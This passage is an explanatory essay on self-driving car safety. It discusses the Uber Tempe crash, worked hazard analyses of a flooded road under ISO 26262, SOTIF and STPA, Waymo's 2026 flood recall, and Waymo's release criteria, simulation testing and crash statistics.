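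NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to advance transparency and safety. The first point has some merit, since the NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of how well an ADS perceives the road would be hard to devise. But a regulator can ask who checks whether operators are using their phones without having such a measure.

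Pennsylvania's experience suggests that this kind of review was feasible. Influenced by the Tempe crash, its transport department published testing guidance four months later. To test above 25 mph, companies needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single operator. All six companies that applied for a permit had to supply further documents or explanations before receiving one. But the process was voluntary, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules like these improve safety.

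In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. NHTSA had said that developers carried out rigorous safety analysis before testing on public roads, which the NTSB called "probably unrealistic". NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a framework for evaluating automated vehicles, but it was again voluntary. As of August 2026, the NTSB listed neither recommendation as closed and reported that there were still no federal risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles.

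### Who answered for the death

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her letter and returned the matter to Maricopa County for further review. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that her lawyer blamed Uber for leaving her without a second employee, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

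The NTSB, which does not determine legal liability, also named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable because the investigators' own evidence showed that an operator's attention would inevitably fade on such a repetitive route. He is right that Uber could not count on sustained attention. But streaming a programme, unlike losing focus, is a choice, and Vasquez knew the rule against using a phone. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company in remarks reported by Automotive Fleet, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

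### Was it foreseeable at the time?

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". That is easier to say afterwards, because investigators know which few decisions mattered. Uber's engineers had to make a great many, often for sensible reasons. Their record also looked reassuring. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the stretch of road where Herzberg died had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, Uber's cars had struck something only twice, and never a person.

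But this was weak evidence of safety. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driving without failures, 50,000 passes without hitting a pedestrian would show, with 95% confidence, only that the cars hit a pedestrian in fewer than one in about 17,000 passes. Operators could also take over, so the record covered the software and the operators together.

It is fairer to judge Uber's foresight only by what it knew, or could easily have learned, before March 18. By then it had trained operators to deal with jaywalkers, caught 18 operators using phones and removed the second person from its cars. SAE International had published guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads in 2015, including advice on training and overseeing operators. In 2017 the NTSB cited overreliance on automation in a fatal Florida crash. UL 4600, a standard for building safety cases for self-driving vehicles, came out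 two years after Herzberg's death, but Uber could have asked without it what would happen if the software missed a pedestrian while the operator was looking at a phone.

A safety review would not necessarily have saved Herzberg, since Uber could have identified the danger and accepted it. An ordinary review might also have missed that the software discarded an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, because reviewers would have had to imagine a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. But Uber did not have to foresee that fault, because a second operator or working emergency brakes could have protected Herzberg regardless of why the software failed to slow the car.

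## Risk analysis before deployment, worked through on a flooded road

Asking what a test car will do if its operator looks away is an informal kind of risk analysis. Developers also have formal methods, each focused on a different source of danger. The easiest way to see how they differ is to apply them all to one hazard. Suppose a driverless car is travelling on a road with a 40 mph limit after heavy rain, and standing water covers its lane.

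The hazard is that the car enters water too deep to cross. Water lifts some of the car's weight off its tyres, so it can no longer steer or brake properly. About 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry a small car away. Depth is hard for both cameras and people to judge from the surface. American safety campaigns have long told drivers to turn around at a flooded road instead of guessing.

### Malfunctions and ISO 26262

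ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction might be a broken sensor, a loose connection or a programming error. In the standard's hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Here, a fault could keep the automated driving system's (ADS's) braking command from reaching the brakes as the car approaches the water.

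| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) | S3 | People in the car could drown |
| Exposure | E0 (too unlikely to consider) to E4 (high probability) | E1 | Most cars meet deep water less than once a year |
| Controllability | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | C3 | Nobody in the car can brake |

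Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The flooded road scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A. An analyst who expected each car to meet deep water a few times a year would choose E2 instead of E1 and get ASIL B.

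The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the parts involved. The flood does not change the level required for the brakes, because the same fault is also dangerous in ordinary traffic. Cars have to slow for other vehicles on almost every trip, which rates E4, so the total is 10 and the braking function needs ASIL D.

If a car's designers specified that the ADS should slow down for water and carry on, the car can drive into a flood and float away even though its sensors, software and ASIL D brakes all work as intended. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 26262 does not address hazards that come from functional insufficiencies or limited performance. The standard would apply if the specification had required the ADS to stop and a programming error had prevented it, but it helps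 much less when nobody wrote that requirement.

The rating scales also fit driverless cars badly. Controllability depends largely on whether a driver could still avoid the harm, so without a driver nearly every serious hazard to the passengers scores C3. Exposure describes how often a single vehicle meets a situation, but if one car meets it once in nine years, a fleet of 3,000 cars can meet it almost every day.

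### Design weaknesses and SOTIF

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but whose design falls short. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's procedure. Engineers start from the specification and list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously, whether or not anything has broken. They may drop a behaviour from the list only if every hazard it creates is either controllable in general or harmless. Driving into deep water creates a hazard that is neither, so it stays on the list.

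This part of the analysis explicitly also covers situations outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). A developer could declare flooded roads outside the ODD, but a cloudburst can flood a road while the car is on it, so the developer still has to work out what the car will do then.

Next, the engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them. On this road, the weakness might be a planning rule that makes the car slow down for water but not stop. The triggering condition is water deep enough to float the car. Engineers who examine either one alone may miss the danger, because the rule is harmless at a puddle and deep water doesn't harm a car that stops before reaching it.

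SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A shallow puddle by the kerb, which the car drives through slowly | Deep water across the lane, which engineers have identified but the car does not yet handle well |
| **Unknown** | An untested pattern of spray from a lorry, which causes no trouble | Floodwater that the ADS takes for an ordinary wet road, before anyone has discovered the mistake |

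The developer tries to make both hazardous areas smaller. For the known scenarios, engineers can improve the design and test it, first the individual parts and then the whole car. They might add a way to estimate depth, program the ADS to stop when it cannot estimate depth, or restrict the service in heavy rain. After any such change, they repeat the analysis from the beginning, because a car that stops for water may create new hazards for the traffic behind it. For the unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long tests with a fleet. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it into the known area, where engineers can work on it, but does not by itself make the car safer.

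After testing, the developer has to support the decision to release the cars by arguing that the remaining risk meets a criterion set earlier. The developer must also plan how to monitor the cars in service and check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

### Wrong instructions and STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers using it ask which people or systems are supposed to keep the car out of deep water, what instructions each can give, and what information each acts on.

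For the flooded road, the control loop starts with the planning software, which sends commands to steer, accelerate and brake. The car's motors and brakes carry them out, and the car moves closer to the water or stops. Cameras, radar and lidar measure the result. The software uses these measurements to update its model of the road, including the distance to the water and perhaps a guess at its depth, and then chooses the next command based on that model.

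A slower loop surrounds this one, in which staff at the operator's centre decide where and when the fleet may drive and send those decisions to the cars as map changes and weather restrictions. They learn about conditions from forecasts, the cars and remote assistants.

STPA then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The command to brake to a stop gives these examples:

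| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the flooded road |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it | The ADS detects deep water, slows down and drives in |
| The controller gives the command when it creates a hazard | The ADS stops in the only lane that other vehicles can still use |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ADS brakes only after the front wheels have entered the water |
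| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The ADS stops, then creeps forward before the water has drained, or stays put while the water rises around it |

Reversing these gives safety constraints that designers can build into the car and test. The ADS must stop before water that covers its lane unless it has evidence that the water is shallow enough to cross. It must stop where following drivers can see it and get past, and it must move away if the water rises and a safe route exists. In the outer loop, staff must take cars off roads likely to flood before the water arrives, and must have a way to recover any car already there.

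Finally, the engineers ask why the ADS might break its constraint. It may treat deep water as shallow because its sensors detect only the surface. The designers may have assumed that slowing down was cautious enough. A remote assistant watching through the cameras may misjudge the depth and tell the car to go on. Each cause needs a different correction, and better brakes would not help with any of them.

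STPA does not produce probabilities. It lists a car that blocks a lane in the same table as a car that floats away, so engineers have to decide by other means which deserves more work. STPA also takes practice. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart had 21 students apply three methods to a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a traffic collision avoidance system. The methods were STPA; fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes; and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from the failure of each part. STPA uncovered more kinds of software safety requirement than the two older methods but took these inexperienced analysts longer.

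Sardar Muhammad Sulaman of Lund University and his colleagues found less of a difference. They applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Both experiments measured what analysts wrote down, not how many crashes a method prevents. They give developers a reason to use more than one method, but no strong reason to abandon the older ones.

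### Estimating the residual risk

To decide whether the car is safe enough, the developer needs an estimate of how often the hazard will hurt someone. For the flooded road, the estimate is a product of three factors:

injuries per million miles = encounters per million miles × chance of a wrong response × chance that a wrong response injures someone.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real fleet.

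| Illustrative quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Encounters with water too deep to cross | 2 per million miles |
| Chance that the ADS drives in | 5% |
| Chance that driving in injures someone | 10% |
| Resulting injuries | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 per million miles |

The result is one injury per 100 million miles. Whether that is acceptable depends on the acceptance criterion, and ISO 21448 lets the developer choose among several principles for setting one. One principle, a positive risk balance, requires the ADS to do no more harm than human drivers. Another requires the developer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible.

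Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from the standard that turns a comparison with human drivers into a number. The hazard is that automatic emergency braking stops a car for no reason and the car behind runs into it. Engineers divide the distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions they have, to get the average distance between collisions. A car with the braking system must travel at least that far between false alarms. Engineers can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

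Suppose people in the area drive 10 billion miles a year and 50 of them are injured after driving into floodwater. That is one injury per 200 million miles. With a safety factor of 2, the criterion becomes one injury per 400 million miles. The ADS has a rate of one per 100 million miles, which is four times the acceptable risk.

The developer could meet the criterion by reducing the chance of a wrong response from 5% to 1.25%, or by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain to reduce the encounters from 2 to 0.5 per million miles. Both changes lower the estimated risk by the same amount, but the second leaves the car just as likely to drive into any deep water it does meet.

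Breaking the risk into factors also makes testing practical. To show with 95% confidence that it met the criterion, the fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a flood injury. To show with the same confidence that the ADS drives into deep water less than 1.25% of the time, it would have to stop in about 240 encounters in a row. At two encounters per million miles, that would take 120 million miles on the road, but a team with a flooded test track could do the 240 runs in days. The track results can replace the road miles only if the estimates for the other two factors are right and the water at the track resembles the water in the city.

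The 5% figure is an average and does not imply that the software chooses at random. It could describe an ADS that occasionally misjudges any flood, or one that handles floods well in daylight but fails almost every time at night. Engineers would want to know which it is before choosing a remedy. If the ADS instead has a rule to slow down and continue, it will drive into deep water nearly every time, and the illustrative risk rises to one injury per 5 million miles, 80 times the criterion.

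Floods also don't fit the Poisson distribution used in the standard's example, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. At two encounters per million miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars each driving 150 miles a day would meet deep water about once a day on average, but it might go weeks without meeting any and then meet it dozens of times in one afternoon. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that an event affecting hundreds of cars at once could invalidate forecasts that assume independent failures. They mention power cuts, overloaded phone networks and faulty software updates, and a flash flood would have the same effect.

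Koopman and Widen argue that meeting the numerical criterion of doing no worse than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient, because the public is likely to object to a repeated pattern of harm that a reasonably cheap change would have prevented. They also want computer drivers to avoid behaviour that would be negligent by the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. These arguments are persuasive on a flooded road. Stopping at water of unknown depth only delays the trip, and a taxi driver who carried a passenger into it would struggle to defend the decision by saying that other drivers do the same.

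Developers want to replace more road driving with cheaper evidence. Betschinske and colleagues searched for published ways to do this and judged each on four points, including whether engineers could quantify the saving and what might invalidate the result. Every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The negative finding is more credible because the work was funded by Continental, a supplier that stands to gain from shorter tests.

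### What learned components add

The calculation assumes that engineers can measure the chance of a wrong response once and then rely on that figure. Learned components make this harder, because deep water is rare in the driving data used to train a neural network. Suppose a developer trains and tests a network on 10 million images, of which one in 100,000 shows a flooded lane. Dividing those 100 images between day and night, still and moving water, and clear and muddy water leaves about a dozen of each kind. A network that failed on all 100 could still score 99.999% on the whole set, so the developer has to test it on floods separately.

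Learned systems are also least dependable in rare cases. Koopman and Widen describe machine learning as generally brittle in novel situations. A person who has never seen a flooded underpass can reason that the road dips, so the water must be deep in the middle. A network may instead react to a feature that usually goes with shallow water, such as a smooth surface reflecting the sky.

Software updates can also introduce risks. If passengers complain that the car brakes for every puddle, the developer may retrain the network to brake less. The same parts of the network handle puddles and floods, so the update can unintentionally make the car less likely to stop for deep water too. The earlier flood tests are then weak evidence of how the new version will behave. Repeating 240 runs after every monthly update would mean 2,880 runs a year. Simulation can make this practical if simulated water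 affects the sensors as real water does.

Three newer documents deal with these problems, and each asks for something different.

| Document | What it asks for | What that could mean for floods |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety goals for AI behaviour, checks on the quality and coverage of data, and monitoring of the AI while it runs | Enough examples of deep water in different light, and an alarm when the network disagrees with other information |
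| UL 4600 | A safety case supported by evidence, with measurements in service to check its claims | A claim that the car stays out of deep water, and a count of the times it does not |
| ISO/TS 5083 | An overall safety approach for automated driving, mainly at Levels 3 and 4, that builds on ISO 26262 and SOTIF | Evidence that water detection, the rule for stopping and the weather restrictions work together |

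The alarm in the first row can be simple. Many driverless cars carry detailed maps, and if a map includes the height of the road, software can compare it with the height of the surface the lidar detects. A surface 40 centimetres above the mapped road would suggest deep water, regardless of the network's output for the image.

UL 4600, whose principal author was Koopman, also affects when engineers write the safety argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier comparison of UL 4600 with ISO 26262 by Hobbs and colleagues. Developers can read ISO 26262 as letting them write the argument just before deployment, but UL 4600 as making it the basis of development. The order matters because engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around what they already have. A company with millions of miles of driving on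 wet roads could easily write a convincing argument about rain and never notice that it had no evidence about floods. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 26262 does allow engineers to repeat earlier steps, so the weakness lies partly in how companies use it.

ISO/TS 5083 brings the separate analyses together but does not settle how much testing is enough. A draft suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving on real roads as the best current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that if developers derived the distance for higher levels the way they do for Level 2, the target would be unreachable. The draft's suggestion is therefore a practical compromise, and that amount of driving seems unlikely to demonstrate a low rate of rare events such as floods.

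### The San Antonio flood and recall 26E026

Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On April 20, the city's airport received 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed." Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Workers recovered it days later. Nobody was hurt, but a passenger could have been.

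Waymo could have foreseen this hazard, and almost certainly did. The ADS was designed to recognise water that might be too deep, and the company described the restrictions it introduced after the event as "additional", which implies that it already had some. KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that another Waymo car had become stranded in San Antonio floodwater earlier in April, which gave the company a specific warning. In SOTIF's terms, deep water was by then a known hazardous scenario.

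The weakness was in how the ADS responded, because according to the recall report it "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on higher-speed roads. This is the first unsafe control action in the STPA table. The report's space for the cause is blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether designers chose this behaviour, in which case an ISO 26262 analysis would probably have missed it, or whether the software failed to carry out an instruction to stop. Waymo has also not published the risk analysis it did before entering San Antonio, so it is unclear whether its engineers overlooked the risk of slowing without stopping or considered it and judged it acceptable.

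On the day of the second flood, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect. Because the company owned every car, it had already applied the interim remedy across the fleet by the time it filed the report.

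That remedy narrowed the ODD, which reduces the number of encounters in the residual-risk calculation but does not change the chance of a wrong response. Staff can close roads in an afternoon, while engineers may need months to improve how a car assesses water. Narrowing the ODD is therefore a sensible way to gain time, but it works only if staff know where the water will be.

On May 20, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) that the storm was so fast and unpredicted that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) also describes how one of the newspaper's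 journalists spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute in a robotaxi that got stuck three times. Waymo said that only one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

The Atlanta reports do not give the speed limit of the road where the car got stuck, so the incident may not exactly match the situation in the recall. Even so, the interim remedy had kept the fleet out of floodwater for a month at most. Waymo responded by withdrawing more cars, and by late May it had suspended service in six cities, including Nashville, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

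When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11, there was still no final remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it. Waymo said at the time that it was working on additional software safeguards.

In San Francisco that autumn, the company again relied on withdrawing its cars. It tracked a storm on November 18 and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of incidents compiled from press reports. It suspended the service at about 11 a.m., after the streets had flooded. One car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard. Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) reported that another stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, where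 two lanes had flooded, and blocked one of the few lanes still passable.

The car on Oak Street stopped for the water, as the San Antonio car should have done, but it blocked a lane. This falls under STPA's second kind of unsafe control action, stopping where that creates a hazard. A developer who corrected only the behaviour in the recall, by adding a rule to stop for water, could expect more cases like this. Blocking a lane is much less dangerous than floating into a creek, but it could hold up an ambulance during a storm.

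On November 22, San Francisco's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to suspend its service there from the next day, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Seven months after the San Antonio flood, either the final software remedy was not in use or Waymo did not trust it to handle heavy rain on its own. Suspending the whole service is the safest restriction, and probably the right one until that changes, but people who depend on robotaxis have to find another way to travel in bad weather.

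### Hazards nobody has thought of

Deep water was an easy hazard to list because people have driven into it for as long as there have been cars. Each method depends on someone listing the hazards. Engineers using ISO 26262 have to imagine a malfunction, and those using SOTIF have to connect a weakness with its trigger. STPA gives engineers four questions to ask about every command, but they must still supply the circumstances in which the command would be dangerous.

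Loba and colleagues call public roads an open context, an environment that designers cannot fully specify in advance because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. New kinds of vehicle appear, cities redesign junctions, and people adopt new habits around driverless cars. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the range of conditions is too large for tests to cover completely.

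Missing hazards also make the calculated residual risk too low. If engineers estimate the risk of 50 hazards and add up the results, a hazard they have not thought of adds nothing to the total. More precise estimates for the 50 known hazards will not correct this omission.

Developers can reduce the problem by sending cars to explore new roads with trained operators on board, studying other companies' mistakes, and asking people outside the design team to attack the safety case. Chen and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write down possible objections, called defeaters, to each claim and must either answer them or openly accept them as residual risk. A useful defeater for the claim that a car is safe in rain would be that its sensors cannot measure how deep the water is.

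Some protections work even when nobody has predicted the particular danger. For example, a car may avoid harm from an unforeseen hazard if it slows down and looks for a safe place to stop whenever it cannot interpret the scene. But the car has to detect when this happens, and a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The protection also does not help if the car recognises a hazard and drives on anyway, as the San Antonio car did with the water.

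Engineers can also estimate how often surprises will occur. I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, that uses the number of event types seen exactly once. Suppose test cars record 10,000 unusual situations, and 50 of them belong to types that appear only once. The chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new type is then about 50 in 10,000, or one in 200. If cars continue to meet new types at that rate, the developer has good reason to delay release or keep operators in the cars. But the estimate holds only for roads and weather like those in the records, and engineers cannot use it to predict what the new situations will be or whether anyone will be hurt in them.

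## Waymo's evidence for driverless release and its crash record

Waymo has probably published more than any other developer about how it decides that a car is ready to operate without a human driver. Its cars have since driven far enough to show fairly well whether those decisions were sound. Nearly all the pre-release evidence comes from Waymo's own staff, but outside researchers have checked parts of the crash record.

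### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo set out its methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company builds a safety case from them. The paper groups hazards by whether they come from the car's hardware and computers, the way the automated driving system (ADS) drives, or the service around it, such as remote assistance and maintenance. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk in each group. The paper describes this approach but does not include the safety case itself.

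Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release.

| Criterion | What reviewers want to know |
|---|---|
| System safety | Have engineers finished the hazard analyses and met the requirements that came out of them? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an attacker exploit a known weakness, and how bad would the result be? |
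| Verification and validation | Which requirements still fail their tests, and how much risk do they add? |
| Collision avoidance testing | Does the ADS respond to other people's dangerous moves at least as well as a model driver? |
| Predicted collision risk | How many collisions per million miles should Waymo expect, compared with human drivers? |
| Impeded progress | How often will the car stop, slow down or get stranded where it should not? |
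| Rules of the road | How often will it break traffic law? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists? |
| High severity | Do the tests cover the situations most likely to cause grave injuries? |
| Conservative severity estimates | What is the worst plausible result of each known software bug? |
| Risk management | Has someone dealt on time with every risk above "very low"? |
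| Field safety | Can staff spot new dangers in the working fleet and suspend the service if necessary? |

Each method has an expert in charge of it, who recommends its targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which later decided on the flood recall, approves the targets before each evaluation and makes the final decision. Setting the targets in advance makes it harder for managers to loosen them for a release they are impatient to launch.

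The board also decides how to release the software. It can start with part of the fleet, cap total mileage, give more of the miles to cities Waymo knows well, or exclude conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain. A cap limits the harm an unknown fault can do, but the first stage may be too short to reveal the fault. If a fault injures one person every 10 million miles on average, a first stage of one million miles has about a 90% chance of passing without an injury from it, and the board may then expand the release with the fault still in place.

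Outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, although the company says single events have blocked or restricted deployments. A separate team writes the safety case, and an independent internal reviewer checks it for bias. But the people in charge of the test methods also help review it, and everyone involved works for Waymo.

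A Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio even though the company's reviewers already knew to ask how rainfall in a new city might affect risk. Eleven months earlier, the same paper had used differences in rainfall between two cities to explain why one release may carry more risk in one place than in another.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo could not drive enough miles before release to measure a death rate, so its researchers studied past fatal crashes involving human drivers. They chose Chandler, Arizona, the Phoenix suburb where the company was running a small driverless service. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from a census of the area's fatal crashes, which kept them from picking only the ones their software would handle well. According to Claims Journal (2021), the simulations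 drew on 72 crashes between 2008 and 2017, including 20 that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes how researchers reconstructed each crash on a computer and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. Across 91 simulations, the software replaced either the initiator, the driver whose surprising action began the conflict, or the responder, who had to react.

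The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it was the initiator. Ordinary lawful driving, such as keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights, was enough. In the other 39 simulations, where it was the responder, it avoided 32 of the collisions (82%).

The perfect score is believable, and it matters because so many deaths begin with somebody speeding or running a light. But it follows almost automatically from building a car that does neither. Chandler's records contained only the mistakes that people make, so they could not have exposed a fault like the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The sample was also small. Even if the 52 crashes were a random sample of future ones, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the software fails in fewer than about 6% of such crashes.

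### An always-attentive driver as the pass mark

The responder's score is harder to interpret because some crashes are unavoidable. Waymo therefore built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger.

The researchers based the model's reaction times on recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model reacts faster when a danger develops suddenly than when one builds up slowly. It simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever gives the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. Nobody drives this attentively all the time, since everyone sometimes glances at a mirror or adjusts the heating.

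*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compared Waymo's software with a model of an attentive driver, placing each in the responder's role in reconstructed fatal crashes. Waymo reported that its software prevented 75% of the collisions and 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the model prevented 62.5% and 84%. The Chandler data included at most 39 responder crashes, so the difference in collisions is fewer than five. The study is stronger evidence that attention saves lives than that the software outperforms an attentive person.

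Waymo then made the model its minimum standard for collision avoidance. Before starting driverless service in a new area, engineers collect dangerous situations from crash databases, recordings of everyday driving and Waymo's own test drives, then simulate the candidate software in each. They sort the situations into groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In every group, the ADS must have no more collisions than the model, and no more that are likely to cause serious injury, so good results with other cars cannot make up for poor results with cyclists. The model also reacts faster in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass.

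Waymo adds tests as its service expands to places such as San Francisco. San Francisco and downtown Phoenix had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as the Chandler area and 34% more street parking, according to Waymo's data. Engineers added tests in which people break away from a crowd or step out from behind double-parked vehicles. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

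### How simulations can mislead

A simulated car may perceive its surroundings more accurately than a real one. Waymo reduces this problem by replaying sensor data recorded on a test track, including its noise, but it must generate artificial data for situations too dangerous to stage. For each launch, it also repeats about 70 of the simulated tests on a track with the same software. The simulation must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track, so any error should be on the cautious side. Staff can't safely stage high-speed crashes between two cars, so they run these checks only with soft dummies, and the simulator has the least direct support in situations where a mistake could do the most damage.

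When Kusano and colleagues ran the same software about ten times, the collision scores almost always stayed within 1.5%. This shows that the scores are repeatable, but they could all be wrong by a similar amount.

Simulated people also react less than real ones. If the ADS brakes hard to avoid one car, the driver behind may hit the Waymo vehicle. Waymo's collision avoidance tests do not estimate this risk, and their collision count excludes impacts to only the rear of the vehicle. Engineers could therefore improve the score by making the vehicle brake harder, even if this caused more rear-end crashes.

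The value of test results depends as much on the choice of situations as on the simulator. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that test results count as evidence only if the developer also validates the tools behind them, including the database of situations and the method of selecting from it. Waymo does not weight its tests by how often each situation occurs, so a pass does not predict a crash rate. Engineers can also improve the software until it passes the tests it failed, which over time makes the score overstate performance in unfamiliar situations. Adding new cases from the road reduces this problem.

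Comparison with NIEON has a subtler weakness, because the model driver starts at the speed and position the ADS had when the conflict began. If the ADS was going too fast for the street, the model starts too fast as well, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

### The record on the road

Waymo's researchers have compared its driverless crashes with those of human drivers several times. They found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

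By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table uses Waymo's published results for these miles. The totals in the first three rows are derived from the differences and percentages it published.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
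| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

The counts include every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or waiting Waymo car, whoever was at fault. They cover only surface streets because Waymo has not yet driven enough on freeways for a useful comparison.

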